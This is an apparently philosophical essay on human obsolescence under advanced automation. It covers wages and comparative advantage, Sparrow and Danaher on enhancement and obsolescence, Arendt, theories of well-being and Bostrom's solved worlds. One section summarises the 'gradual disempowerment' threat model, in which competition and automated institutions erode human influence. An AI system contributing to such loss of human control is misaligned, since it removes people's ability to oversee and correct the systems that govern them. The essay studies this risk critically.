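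None of this is close to general obsolescence. A researcher no laboratory needs can still raise children, run marathons and study the machines' results. The Nautilus essay describes a hypothetical visit from aliens who already know everything our scientists hope to discover. Scientists wouldn't be bored, because learning what the aliens knew might take generations, and the essay predicts something similar if AI solves our scientific problems. This is encouraging for people who go into science to understand the world, but it leaves open how they would earn a living.

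### Bread, candles and wages

Economists have a well-known reason to expect that people will have useful work even if machines outdo them at everything. Suppose a person can make 1 loaf or 5 candles in an hour, and a machine can make 100 of either. Each candle the machine makes takes the time in which it could have made a loaf, while each candle the person makes takes only the time for a fifth of a loaf. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in candles.

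Suppose a village has one such person and one machine for an hour, and wants 50 candles and as much bread as possible. If the person bakes one loaf, the machine makes 50 candles and 50 loaves, for a total of 51 loaves. If the person makes 5 candles instead, the machine has to make only 45, which leaves it time to bake 55 loaves. The village gets four more loaves when the person does what they are least bad at, so a worker who is worse at everything is still worth employing.

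The village benefits because its machine has only one hour. Now suppose that anyone can hire as many machine hours as they like for 1 dollar each. A machine makes 100 candles an hour, so a candle costs 1 cent. A person makes 5 candles an hour, and no employer will pay more than 5 cents for them, since a machine could make them for that amount. Baking would earn the person only 1 cent an hour. The person still has something to do, and making candles is still the better choice, but their wage can't exceed 5 cents an hour.

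Whether anyone could live on that wage depends on what they have to buy. Bread also costs 1 cent a loaf, so an hour of candle-making pays 5 cents and buys five loaves, more than the person could bake in that time. But machines can't produce more land. If a plot to live on costs 2 dollars a day, the person must make candles for 40 hours to pay for one day. If machine hours later fall to 10 cents, bread gets cheaper in proportion, but the wage drops to half a cent an hour and the same plot takes 400 hours. Rents might even rise, because the owners of machines need land to put them on.

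The calculation assumes that buyers don't care who made the candle, but some may pay extra for a handmade one. The Nautilus essay describes how cheap, accurate quartz watches devastated the Swiss watch industry in the 1970s, and how the industry recovered by selling elaborate mechanical watches as displays of skill. Such a market can support some makers well, but their number is limited by how many customers value the work and can afford it.

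People might also live on something other than wages. Ignoring running costs, someone who owned one of the machines and hired it out for an hour would earn as much as a candle-maker earns in 20 hours. In such a world, whether people live comfortably depends mostly on who owns the machines or how governments share out what they produce. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?*, Danaher (2017) separates this question of distribution from the question of what people will do with their lives, and addresses only the second. The separation is useful for philosophers, but people need basics such as housing before pursuits like chess can console them.

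### Sparrow's "yesterday's child"

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015) that obsolescence would be bad for people even if they were healthier and more capable than we are. He starts from the annoyance of buying a phone and knowing that a better one will appear within months. He then supposes that technologies for enhancing human bodies and brains improve at a similar pace, so that an enhancement looks clumsy after five years and embarrassing after ten. People could replace an old exoskeleton, but they would be stuck with some of the most powerful enhancements, because doctors would have to make them by altering an embryo or fitting an implant while a child's brain was still developing.

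At present, people spend perhaps 20 or 30 years near the height of their powers relative to others. Sparrow expects this period to shrink to two or three years in a person's early twenties, followed by a long decline as better-equipped people grow up. In this "enhanced rat race", as he calls it, people would compete furiously during their few good years, then spend decades regretting that they hadn't waited for better enhancements. Longer lives would mean more years out of date. Even people who wanted a better memory for its own sake would still lose jobs and status to younger people with better memories.

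Each person has a reason to take the enhancement, because refusing it means falling behind even sooner, but everyone might prefer that it were not on offer. Sparrow therefore suggests that it could be rational to ban enhancements that people can't update.

In *Yesterday's Child*, Sparrow (2019) applies the argument to gene editing. Parents who conceive a child in 2030 choose the best genes available, but children conceived in 2035 have better ones, and those conceived in 2040 better still. By the parents' own values, their child soon becomes inferior. Sparrow thinks this is worse than having one's skills go out of date. A worker can often retrain, is usually out of date in only one part of life, and identifies less with a skill than people do with their genes.

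Sparrow also thinks that enhancing each generation would change what it means to be human. Progress implies a goal, so making each generation "better" than the last encourages people to rank human beings by how close they are to that goal. Only products become obsolete in this way. Habermas objected that editing a child's genes makes the child partly the work of someone else's intentions. Sparrow adds that the child would also be dated, like a particular year's model of a product.

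Sparrow draws attention to the people who would live through the transformation, each among successors who had surpassed them, whereas those who look forward to it tend to picture the beings who would exist at the end. He admits that his argument depends on the pace of change. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* calls rapid progress in gene editing an "empirical speculation". If significant improvements took decades, as they have in psychiatry, Sparrow thinks people might accept obsolescence in return for them, since they already put up with something like it as they age.

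Danaher replies that Sparrow worries about the wrong rivals. Human biology has changed little in 40,000 years, and in that time people have mostly become obsolete relative to machines and new ways of organising society, not relative to better humans. Danaher thinks this affects how bad obsolescence is. If a factory closes because nobody wants its product, the workers suffer together and may support each other. But if the owner fires half of them for poor performance, the community is more likely to break up in bitterness. He suggests that losing to machines is more like the closure, because nobody has failed or lost out to a neighbour.

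Danaher's hope of avoiding resentment is plausible when machines replace everyone in a trade at once. But often some workers keep their jobs and use the machines. If a law firm keeps the lawyers who get the most out of AI and dismisses the others, those dismissed have lost to their colleagues as well as to a machine, and they seem likely to resent it.

Danaher is more convincing when he asks which form of obsolescence Sparrow has in mind. People whose enhancements are out of date can still make friends, play games and enjoy a drink, so they aren't obsolete in general. They may believe that they are, but this belief depends on a culture that values people for outperforming each other, and cultures can change. Sparrow could answer that a society keen on enhancement is the least likely to change in this way, because enhancement starts from dissatisfaction with what people are. In *Embracing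 Human Obsolescence*, a direct reply to Sparrow, Danaher suggests that people might enhance their capacity for playfulness or mindfulness instead of their productivity. That is possible, but parents who fear their child will fall behind will probably not choose those enhancements.

### The case for welcoming obsolescence

Danaher goes further and gives two arguments for welcoming obsolescence. The first is that it can free people from standards that others impose on them. Some of these standards are evil. In Nazi Germany, a fit young man would have felt enormous pressure to serve the regime's aims, while someone too old or weak to be of use might have escaped it. Others are merely oppressive. Danaher quotes the eighteenth-century writer Anne-Thérèse de Lambert, who thought that old age liberated women from "the tyranny of opinion". Most people today must make themselves employable, and he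 thinks many would be relieved if nobody expected it of them. Even good standards limit the freedom of people who can't choose them.

The Nazi example also exposes a flaw in the argument, since the regime murdered disabled people partly because it regarded them as useless. Danaher sees the danger, adding that the society must treat its obsolete members humanely and calling this possibly "a big if". People who are useful to the powerful have to put up with their demands, but they can also refuse to work until their own demands are met. A population that nobody needs loses this protection and depends on goodwill. The liberation Danaher describes is real, but people would be wise to secure their income and rights before welcoming it.

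People also probably don't want to be free of outside standards altogether. A chess player doesn't control the rules, the ratings or the opponent, and someone who could ignore them wouldn't be playing chess. Paid work is oppressive because most people can't afford to leave it, not because it has standards.

Danaher's second argument is for building a "culture of obsolescence", in which people put games, relationships and bodily pleasures first and do not measure themselves by what they contribute. If automation works as promised, it will bring better and cheaper goods, and its main drawback will be making people obsolete. That is a major problem only where people regard obsolescence as a tragedy, so a culture that welcomed it would get the benefits without the drawback. To show that such a life needn't be empty, he draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that particular activities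 have goods and virtues of their own. A chess player, for example, can become decisive, courageous and gracious without being useful to anybody.

Danaher himself raises the hard case of Albert, who has wanted to be a surgeon since his early teens and spends twenty years learning how. Just as he finishes, a robot appears that vastly outperforms him. Albert chose this standard himself, so being released from it does not liberate him. Danaher agrees that this is bad for Albert, but doubts that the choice was entirely his own. Albert picked from the careers his society offered, and that society had taught him that a successful career is the main route to happiness. In a different culture, he might have wanted something else.

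That might spare future Alberts, but it doesn't help this one. It also proves too much, because a chess player's love of chess is her own even though she chose from the games her society happened to have. What Albert has lost depends on why he wanted to be a surgeon. If he wanted sick people to recover, the robot gives him more of what he wanted. If he loved exercising the skill, he is worse off than the chess player, because he can't decently operate for his own satisfaction when his patients would be safer with the robot. He could still practice on a simulator, but part of what absorbs a surgeon is that someone's life depends on the work.

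Albert may also have wanted to be the person who made the patients well. This wish is very common, and a culture of obsolescence can't satisfy it, because the patients would have to need him. They recover whether he is there or not, and if he did the same work in a simulator, nobody would recover as a result.

The disputed premise is what Danaher calls the "contributivist" ethos, the view that a life has worth through what it contributes to society. In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, he argues that obsolescence is a crisis only for people who value lives this way. That is true of the strong version, on which contribution is the only or main thing that gives a life worth. The strong version implies that Albert's life lost most of its worth on the day the robot arrived, and that the same is true of people too ill to contribute anything. Few would accept this if it were stated plainly, and many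 philosophers hold that people have worth that doesn't depend on their usefulness. But someone can reject the strong version and still think that contributing is one of the things that make a life go well. On this weaker view, Albert has lost something important, although his life is worth as much as it ever was.

The obsolescence argument needs even more than the strong version, because its premise is that human beings have a point because they do some things better than anything else does. A nurse contributes a great deal without being the best nurse in the hospital, and would still contribute if machines were better than every nurse but there were too few of them to do all the work. So machines could surpass us at everything without depriving contributivists of what they care about, as long as people still needed each other's help.

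In comfortable dependence, people contribute nothing of consequence, because machines produce and decide all of it. A strict contributivist, who thinks a life has worth only if it contributes, has to call the lives in that future worthless, however pleasant they are, and will prefer stasis, where nurses and bakers are still in demand. Someone who holds the weaker view, that contributing is one good among others, will see a real loss in comfortable dependence, but one that the end of drudgery and disease might outweigh. Danaher's culture of obsolescence would suit this future very well.

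### Shame before machines, and labourers without labour

People haven't always thought of themselves chiefly as workers or makers. In the 1950s, two German-born philosophers doubted that this self-image would last, given the machines it had led people to build.

Günther Anders published *The Obsolescence of the Human* in German in 1956, and Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) describes the December 2025 edition as the first English translation. One of the book's main ideas is "Promethean shame", named after the Titan who stole fire for humanity in Greek myth. RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) explains it as a strange feeling of inadequacy before our own inventions. People see how precise and reliable their inventions are and feel embarrassed by comparison. According to the reference entry *Günther Anders*, he thought we are embarrassed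 "that we were born and not manufactured".

Pride would be a more natural reaction than shame, since the makers deserve credit for the machine. A teacher is usually pleased when a pupil overtakes her. People feel ashamed only if they already judge themselves by standards that suit manufactured goods, such as precision, uniformity and freedom from faults. In Danaher's terms, this is perceived obsolescence, and it can exist while people are still perfectly useful. Becoming more like a product would not help. Anders's ashamed human wishes to have been manufactured, but Sparrow's "yesterday's child" was partly manufactured and feels inferior because the manufacturer has since brought out something better.

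Like Landmann and Gehlen, Anders thought human beings were unfinished, and he wasn't nostalgic for a natural life without machines. Political Theology Network's *Promethean Speculations* traces this view to his early work, in which humans are indeterminate by nature and even "superfluous in the world". If that is right, people never had a set function that machines could take over. They made themselves useful to one another, and could presumably do so again in other ways.

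*The Human Condition* (Arendt, 1958) divides human activity into labour, work and action. Labour, such as baking bread, meets the needs of biological life. It never ends, because people use up its products almost as soon as they have them. Work produces lasting things, such as tables, houses and tools, which make up a world that can outlive its makers. Action, such as founding a town or organising a protest, takes place directly between people, each of whom is different and can begin something nobody expected. Unlike labour and work, it doesn't consist in making anything.

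Arendt thought that modern societies had come to treat every activity as a way of earning a living. In a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, she observes that even presidents and kings regard their offices as jobs. She feared that automation would then produce "a society of laborers without labor", freeing people from the only activity they still knew how to value. She thought nothing could be worse, even though she ranked labor below work and action.

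Her ranking is open to question. Caring for a baby or a dying parent is labour in her sense, since it serves the needs of life and leaves no lasting object, yet many people would count it among the most important things they have done. They might mind losing it to a machine far more than losing the chance to make tables. But the three categories help to identify what machines threaten. People will still have bread and tables if machines make them, but a machine can't take part in politics on my behalf in the same way, because if it forms the opinion and persuades the others, I haven't acted.

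Arendt and Danaher both blame a culture that values people by their jobs, but they would replace it with different things. Danaher's examples are games, relationships and pleasures, most of which people can enjoy in private. Arendt worried about people so absorbed in consumption that they took no responsibility for the world they shared, and she might see the same problem in a society of contented chess players. She would want people to spend the time that machines save on public life. Comfortable dependence rules this out, because people can still hold meetings but the machines have already made every decision of consequence.

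## Self-direction and the good life when machines do the work

Arendt would object to comfortable dependence because of what it does to public life. It is harder to say whether the dependent people themselves are worse off, since they live long lives and are healthy, safe and content. Whether they still lack something depends on what makes a life good for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being.

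### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually group theories of well-being into three families, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain. Desire theorists hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, can benefit even people who neither enjoy nor want them. In *Perfectionism* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed putting things on the list because they develop human nature. He had in mind our bodily capacities and our capacities to understand the world and to form and carry out ambitious plans.

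Hedonists approve of comfortable dependence, but Bentham, who measured pleasure by its intensity and duration, would also have to approve of some very odd lives. Suppose a soul waiting to be born can choose between eighty years as a human and a much longer life as an oyster that feels one faint pleasure. If the human life contains a million units of pleasure and the oyster gets one unit a year, then on Bentham's measure the oyster's life is better if it lasts more than a million years. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by arguing that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are better in quality than any amount of the oyster's kind. But this gives him little reason to object to comfortable dependence, since people living that way would have all day to read Shakespeare.

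Desire theorists have the same difficulty as the preference model, since people who grew up with the machines may not want to run anything. The Encyclopedia describes an orphan, trained as a monk since early childhood, who can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what those lives are like, so he stays. He gets what he wants, yet he might have been better off outside. One remedy is to ask what he would want if he knew all the facts. But suppose a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers conclude that wanting something isn't enough to make it good. Others accept that this is the best life for her, and they should also accept comfortable dependence if well-informed people would want it.

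A perfectionist would see both good and bad in comfortable dependence. People living this way can run marathons and study physics, perhaps with better teachers than anyone has now, but they can't carry out plans that change much beyond their own circle, such as ending a disease or founding a state. How bad this is depends on whether people need consequential projects to develop their capacity to plan or can develop it through a hard enough hobby.

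Someone who values self-direction can count it as one of the things that make a life go well in their own right. A contented dependant may complain that this is elitist, since it implies that she lacks something she has never missed. The complaint has some force, but accepting a theory of well-being doesn't entitle anyone to interfere with her. Someone can think the dependant's life would go better if she had more say in it, and still think she should be free to live as she likes.

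*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, reviews studies of people who already live without ordinary jobs, including the unemployed, retirees and lottery winners. Unemployed people's day-to-day feelings often hold steady while their satisfaction with life falls and their health suffers. A hedonist who looked only at daily moods would miss much of this harm. Retirees generally do well if they chose to retire, although they risk cognitive decline and may lose a little of their sense of purpose. When unemployed people reach retirement age, their well-being can rise even if their income and routine stay the same, so part of the earlier harm seems to come from the expectation that they should have a job.

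None of these groups lives in comfortable dependence. Retirees can vote, and those who volunteer help people who need them. The evidence suggests that many people can live happily without paid work, but it can't show how they would live if nobody needed anything from them.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that never breaks down and can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. While plugged in, you won't know that you are. If only experience mattered, you should plug in. Nozick thought this would be a mistake, because we want to do certain things and be a certain way, and the machine would limit us to "a man-made reality". A desire theorist can agree with him, since someone who wants to write a great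 novel doesn't get what they want by only having the experience of writing one.

Hedonists can reply that people's reluctance to plug into the experience machine is a poor guide to what is good for them. People tend to get more pleasure from novels and friends when they care about them for their own sake than when they aim directly at pleasure. Someone who cares about them in that way will be reluctant to plug in even if hedonism is true. People may also be reluctant because they are attached to the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine discovering that they had been on such a machine all along, many of them preferred to stay on it. These replies don't establish hedonism, but they weaken the thought experiment as evidence against it.

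Not all of Nozick's reasons for refusing the experience machine apply to comfortable dependence. People living in comfortable dependence have real friends, know their situation, and really climb the mountains they think they are climbing, so someone who refuses the experience machine because it would deceive them can accept this life. A person who refuses because they want to do things has more reason to hesitate, depending on what they want to do. They can still write a novel, but they can't bring about world peace if machines have already done so.

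### From agents to recipients

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher describes how people might become less like moral agents and more like moral patients when machines do the work. A moral agent understands moral rules, can act on them and takes responsibility for the result. A moral patient can be harmed or helped, and others have duties towards it, but it doesn't set and pursue moral goals of its own. Adults are normally both, while babies are almost entirely patients. Danaher accepts that robots can't take away anyone's status as an agent, but he compares agency to a muscle that weakens without exercise. He has in mind people like the passengers in the film *Wall-E*, whom well-meaning robots carry around a spaceship on motorised chairs and supply with junk food and entertainment.

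His argument has two premises:

1. Anything that suppresses our moral agency, and makes us behave more like patients, threatens some of the foundational values of our civilisation.
2. Present and future trends in robotics and AI are likely to do this.
3. So these trends threaten some of those foundational values.

In support of premise 1, Danaher points out that liberal states justify people's rights by their capacity to run their own lives, and that slaves and women had to struggle for recognition as agents. For premise 2, he considers what people might turn to as machines take over. They lose their jobs first, and with them a place to provide for others and develop virtues. They could devote themselves to politics instead, but governments increasingly rely on algorithms. An official who refuses someone welfare because a program flags possible fraud, without understanding why it did so,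 is little more than a "rubber stamp". People would still have their private lives, but they already use software to choose their dates and remind them to exercise.

Berman Chan, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, replies that Danaher needs to support both the assumption that AI will be friendly enough not to destroy us and the assumption that people will mostly give in to the temptation to rely on it too much. The first is true by stipulation in the scenario of comfortable dependence. The second is a psychological claim, and some evidence goes against it. According to Chan and colleagues, the vast majority of lottery winners choose to keep working, even after large wins. But lottery winners return to jobs where somebody needs them, so their example doesn't settle what people would do if nobody needed their work.

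Danaher also calls a basic income an "agency-denying solution", because people would receive money without producing anything. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) raises a similar worry about a "meaning vacuum" and proposes using the gains from AI to fund socially valuable jobs for everyone. Danaher's description seems too harsh. Heirs live on money they didn't earn, and some of them use it to run charities or stand for office. Agency depends on what people can do with the money. A guaranteed job would help if it gave people something worth doing that machines didn't do, such as visiting an old man who wanted human company. If a machine could do the job just as well and the state paid a person only to give them a purpose, the worker would be as much a recipient as someone on a basic income.

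Danaher concludes that AI threatens certain values on which our civilisation rests. A hedonist, who may think that a contented civilisation could manage without those values, can accept his whole argument without alarm.

### Why institutions have served people

Danaher's passengers at least have machines that go on looking after them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that this would last. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well so far, though with terrible exceptions. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters even more that the systems can't work without people.

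Most people can buy what they want because employers need their work and pay them for it. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If machines replace workers, they lose their wages, and firms have less reason to produce what people want unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 of revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would cost it most of its income, so it has a strong reason to listen to workers. If taxes on machines later bring in $95 and taxes on wages only $5, the same strike would hardly matter. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-funded states, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Human soldiers and police can also refuse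 to attack a crowd, and a government with automated forces would no longer have to worry about such a refusal.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas have spread only when people adopted them and passed them on. An ideology that badly harmed its followers therefore tended to disappear when their community failed. Machines that produce ideas and exchange them with each other could keep such an ideology alive regardless of its effect on people.

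All of this can happen through competition, without a plot or disobedient machines. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human generals fears losing a war. People also can't count on one system to correct another. If the state replaces employers and pays everyone an income, people will rely on the state more than ever at a time when it no longer needs them.

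Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Comfortable dependence is an extreme but stable form of relative disempowerment. Their argument gives a reason to think it would be hard to sustain, because people without influence could do little to stop their living conditions from getting worse.

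In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks people would notice what was happening, organise and fight about it, and that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrived. His objection makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but conflict can still end badly, and people lose power to resist as machines take over. Workers can win a strike while employers still need them, so the outcome depends heavily on how early people react.

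Another gap in the argument is that a system that no longer needs people may still have other reasons to serve them. People look after elderly parents who can do nothing for them in return. Machines might be built to care about people in a similar way, or people might write protections into law while they still have the power. Kulveit and colleagues answer that even if each machine did exactly what its user asked, competition between firms and states could still push the whole system away from what people want. Goodwill in individual machines is therefore not enough, and someone would also have to limit the competition.

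The Gulf states give some idea of how comfort and dependence can go together. In 2001, most of them employed over 60 per cent of their national workforce in the public sector. Chan and colleagues report that such jobs can sustain high well-being but can also create a risky dependency. Citizens may live very well for as long as the money and the goodwill last. But these states still need human soldiers and officials, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if a government needed no people at all.

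### Two complaints about losing control

People who object to losing control to machines may mean that it is dangerous, that it is bad even if all goes well, or, often, both. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists a risk called "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers both people having less control and people "losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory".

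We can separate the complaints by imagining a perfect guarantee that the machines will keep everyone healthy, safe and content forever. Someone who objected only to the danger would then have no complaint left. Comfortable dependence is defined to include this guarantee, so the danger is a reason to doubt that anyone who aimed for that future would get it, not an objection to the future as described.

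The complaint that losing power is dangerous requires only a thin account of agency, in which people have preferences and some power to satisfy them, like the agents in economic models. On this account, losing power is bad because people may stop getting what they want. Kulveit and colleagues rely mostly on this account, since they call a system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. When they discuss culture, they also have to appeal to human welfare, because machines that shape people's wishes create the same problem for this account as for the preference model.

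The argument that losing control is bad in itself depends on the claim that self-direction is part of a good life. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) comes close to the idea of self-direction by describing humanity's control as its collective capacity to "set and reset goals", and not just to achieve them. If machines chose people's goals, people would have lost control in this sense even if the machines fulfilled every goal. The abstract of a lecture for the Global Priorities Institute calls people's ability to make decisions that shape their lives "a fundamental value".

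In one sentence about the economy, Kulveit and colleagues write that even if quality of life didn't fall, there would be "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources to its chosen ends. A hedonist could accept everything they say about wages, taxes and armies and still reject this claim.

People can rely on others and still direct their own lives, as a patient does when she takes a good doctor's advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes deference from disempowerment for this reason. On its account, deferring to a machine disempowers people if it leads, for example, to a distorted view of reality or to value judgments that aren't authentically theirs. But people living in comfortable dependence could have accurate beliefs and authentic values and still have no power to act on them beyond their private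 lives.

An obvious reply is that most people already have little power of that sort. One vote among fifty million almost never decides an election, and nobody asks the average citizen where to build a port. The loss may therefore fall mainly on presidents and chief executives. But a citizen today belongs to a group that does decide things, and she can argue with the others and sometimes change their minds. In comfortable dependence, the group decides nothing, so nobody's arguments affect the outcome. It is less certain that this is a serious loss for someone who never takes part in those arguments.

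Both complaints apply on a small scale to financially dependent spouses. Chan and colleagues found that these spouses' well-being depends more on whether they chose and prefer the arrangement than on whether they work. They also found that dependence can make a bad relationship harder to leave and make a person vulnerable if the support ends. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, would add that a wife whose husband could overrule her at any time is unfree even if he is kind and never does it. If they are right, a machine with unlimited power over people also makes them unfree, however well it treats them.

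### Games in Utopia

Optimists think people could still lead excellent lives after permanently losing control of the large decisions, and several point to games to explain why. The philosopher Bernard Suits laid the groundwork for this argument in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle insect from Aesop's fable. His short definition of playing a game, which Hurka quotes in *Games and the Good*, is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

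The full definition has four parts, which golf illustrates. Golfers try to get a ball into a hole, a goal they could describe without mentioning golf. The rules allow only certain means. They rule out more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, so a player has to hit the ball with a club when it would be easier to carry it to the hole and drop it in. Finally, players accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible. A commuter who walks to work because a strike has stopped the trains also uses an inefficient means, but she isn't playing a game, because she would take the train if she could.

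Suits then imagines a Utopia where machines instantly meet every material need, nobody has psychological troubles, and scientists have discovered everything. People have no work to do and nobody to rescue. Someone who wants to build a house or investigate nature can do so only by refusing the easier way, which makes the activity a game. Suits concludes that game-playing is the ideal of existence, because it is what people would do if they didn't have to do anything. This seems too strong, since people in his Utopia could also sit in the sun, listen to music or enjoy each other's company, none of which involves trying to overcome obstacles. But the optimists only need games to be one good way to fill a life.

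Danaher builds on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). In his "virtual utopia", which doesn't require headsets, people knowingly pursue activities whose stakes are trivial compared with those of survival and work. They would develop skills, form friendships and compete in games, and they could move between communities that suited different tastes. This goes some way towards answering his own worry about moral patiency. Chess players make plans, accept responsibility for their mistakes and treat opponents fairly or unfairly, so they exercise agency in a way that the passengers in *Wall-E* do not. This answer works better for private life than for politics, because the players' decisions don't affect how the machines run society.

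### Bostrom's solved worlds

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and govern it well, and asks what they would then live for. A greyhound chases a mechanical lure, he remarks, but what would it do with the lure if it caught it? He distinguishes several kinds of solved world, each of which solves more problems than the one before:

- In a *governance and culture utopia*, people have good laws and customs, but they still work and some things are scarce.
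- In a *post-scarcity utopia*, everyone has plenty of material goods.
- In a *post-work utopia*, machines do all the jobs.
- In a *post-instrumental utopia*, human effort serves no practical purpose at all.
- In a *plastic utopia*, people can also reshape their own bodies and minds as they wish.

A post-instrumental world goes well beyond a post-work one. Someone without a job may still have to go to the gym to stay fit and study to learn Greek. Daniel S. Smith points out on a Times of Israel blog that Bill Gates, who doesn't need to work, still has to brush his own teeth. In a post-instrumental world, Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, tiny robots could train your muscles while you slept, and AI could edit Greek into your brain. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks a culture of leisure could deal with it. He is more worried by "deep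 redundancy", in which nothing people do is useful even to themselves. Comfortable dependence necessarily involves the loss of jobs but need not involve the muscle-training robots, so people living in it are better placed than those Bostrom is trying to defend.

Bostrom builds his defence of life in a solved world step by step. People could have immense pleasure, which is enough for a hedonist. Readers who think pleasure can be empty may be more impressed by the quality of the experience, since people with enhanced minds could appreciate beauty and truth far more deeply than we do. Those who find this too passive can add activities pursued for their own sake. If these seem aimless, AI could design engaging challenges that use all of people's abilities, which he calls "artificial purpose". Finally, people could get purposes from their traditions and from one another. Arena Magazine's *A Solved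 World* describes his example of the "gift of purpose", in which a friend needs you, personally, to do something.

Such lives might still lack meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, and redundant people produce none. Bostrom replies that a virtuous person can love and appreciate the good without producing it, and asks why that shouldn't be enough. He develops his own theory of meaning to show that it could be. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but points out that Bostrom doesn't defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure, which we would need to know to decide whether the trade was worthwhile.

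### Whether chosen obstacles are enough

One objection to games and artificial purposes is that their obstacles aren't real. When a climber in a solved world struggles up a cliff, a machine could put her on the summit in seconds, and it will catch her if she falls. The cliff is an obstacle only because she has agreed to treat it as one. Unlike a doctor in an epidemic, she has to pretend that something depends on her.

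Near the end of Suits's book, the Grasshopper imagines some of the people in Utopia deciding that their lives are hardly worth living if they are merely games. Rather than admit that they are playing, these people start to deceive themselves into believing that houses built by people are better than houses made by machines, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again.

One reply is that real stakes usually mean somebody will suffer if the work goes badly, and nobody should keep an epidemic going to give doctors a purpose. That is right, but it doesn't show that a doctor loses nothing when the epidemic ends. We can be glad it is over and still think she has lost something that a game can't replace.

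Another reply is that achievement has value even when its goal doesn't. In *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, Hurka (2019) presents Suits's view that successful game players are the purest example of the achievement people yearn for. The ball in the hole is worthless in itself, so the value of a fine round of golf must lie in how the player got it there. John Tasioulas disagrees about the source of the value. According to *Games and the Good Life*, he thinks achievement in a game is worth something only if playing the game is independently good, typically because play itself is good. Either view allows for good lives when machines do the work. But neither implies that winning at golf is as great an achievement as ending an epidemic with equal skill, and most people would probably say that ending the epidemic is worth more.

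Bostrom's gift of purpose seems to provide real stakes on a small scale. If your sister wants you to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice can't take your place, and she will be hurt if you don't come. This works only as long as people still want things from particular people. The wish must also be sincere. If your sister doesn't care whether you sing and asks only to give you something to do, her request is like a job created under a guaranteed-job scheme to keep you busy.

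Weddings don't restore people's power to shape their society, however. For that, they would have to keep some important decisions for themselves, even though machines would decide better. Citizens might, for example, write their country's health budget without consulting a machine. They would take on this difficulty voluntarily, as players of a game do, but its consequences would be real and involuntary, since some patients would die who would have lived under the machine's budget. A defender of self-direction has to say how many deaths it would be worth, or limit it to decisions where mistakes do less harm, such as what to teach children about history or how a town should look. A life with that much self-direction would no longer fit the definition of comfortable dependence, but it would keep most of the comfort.

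### Boredom, death and the value of limits

Some philosophers think a good life needs limits that machines might remove, especially death.

Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that we would be wrong to want to live for ever. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who takes an elixir and stays 42 for three hundred years. By then everything bores her, and she refuses to take any more. Williams explains her boredom as a loss of what he calls categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive. Wanting to see one's children grow up is a categorical desire, whereas wanting dinner only assumes that one will be alive this evening. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would run out of categorical desires. If a person avoided this by changing into someone with quite different desires, it wouldn't be clear that the original person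 had any reason to look forward to that future.

*Would immortality be desirable?* (2012) divides the objections to Williams into those that question his conditions for a recognisably human existence and those that deny that we would use up our desires. Donald Bruckner takes the second approach. People forget, so an old favourite can become fresh again. Appetites return after a rest, and other people keep inventing new things to want. Boredom also depends a lot on temperament, since some people are tired of life at fifty and others could happily garden for a thousand years. People can also change their desires without becoming someone else, as most do between ten and sixty. Williams may well have described what would happen to some of us, but he doesn't show that it would happen to everyone. And someone who can die when she has had enough, as Elina could, risks much less than someone who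 can't.

Martha Nussbaum gives a different reason for valuing limits in "Transcending Humanity", an essay in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers Odysseus an ageless, immortal life on her island, but he chooses to go home to his ageing wife. Readers tend to think he chose well, and Nussbaum suggests this is because so much of what we admire in people depends on their vulnerability. The gods can't be courageous in battle, because they can't be killed. Beings who could instantly be anywhere could hardly race each other. Nussbaum thinks we are right to fight disease and try to live longer, and that doing so is itself a human excellence, but she rejects the wish to leave the human condition behind altogether.

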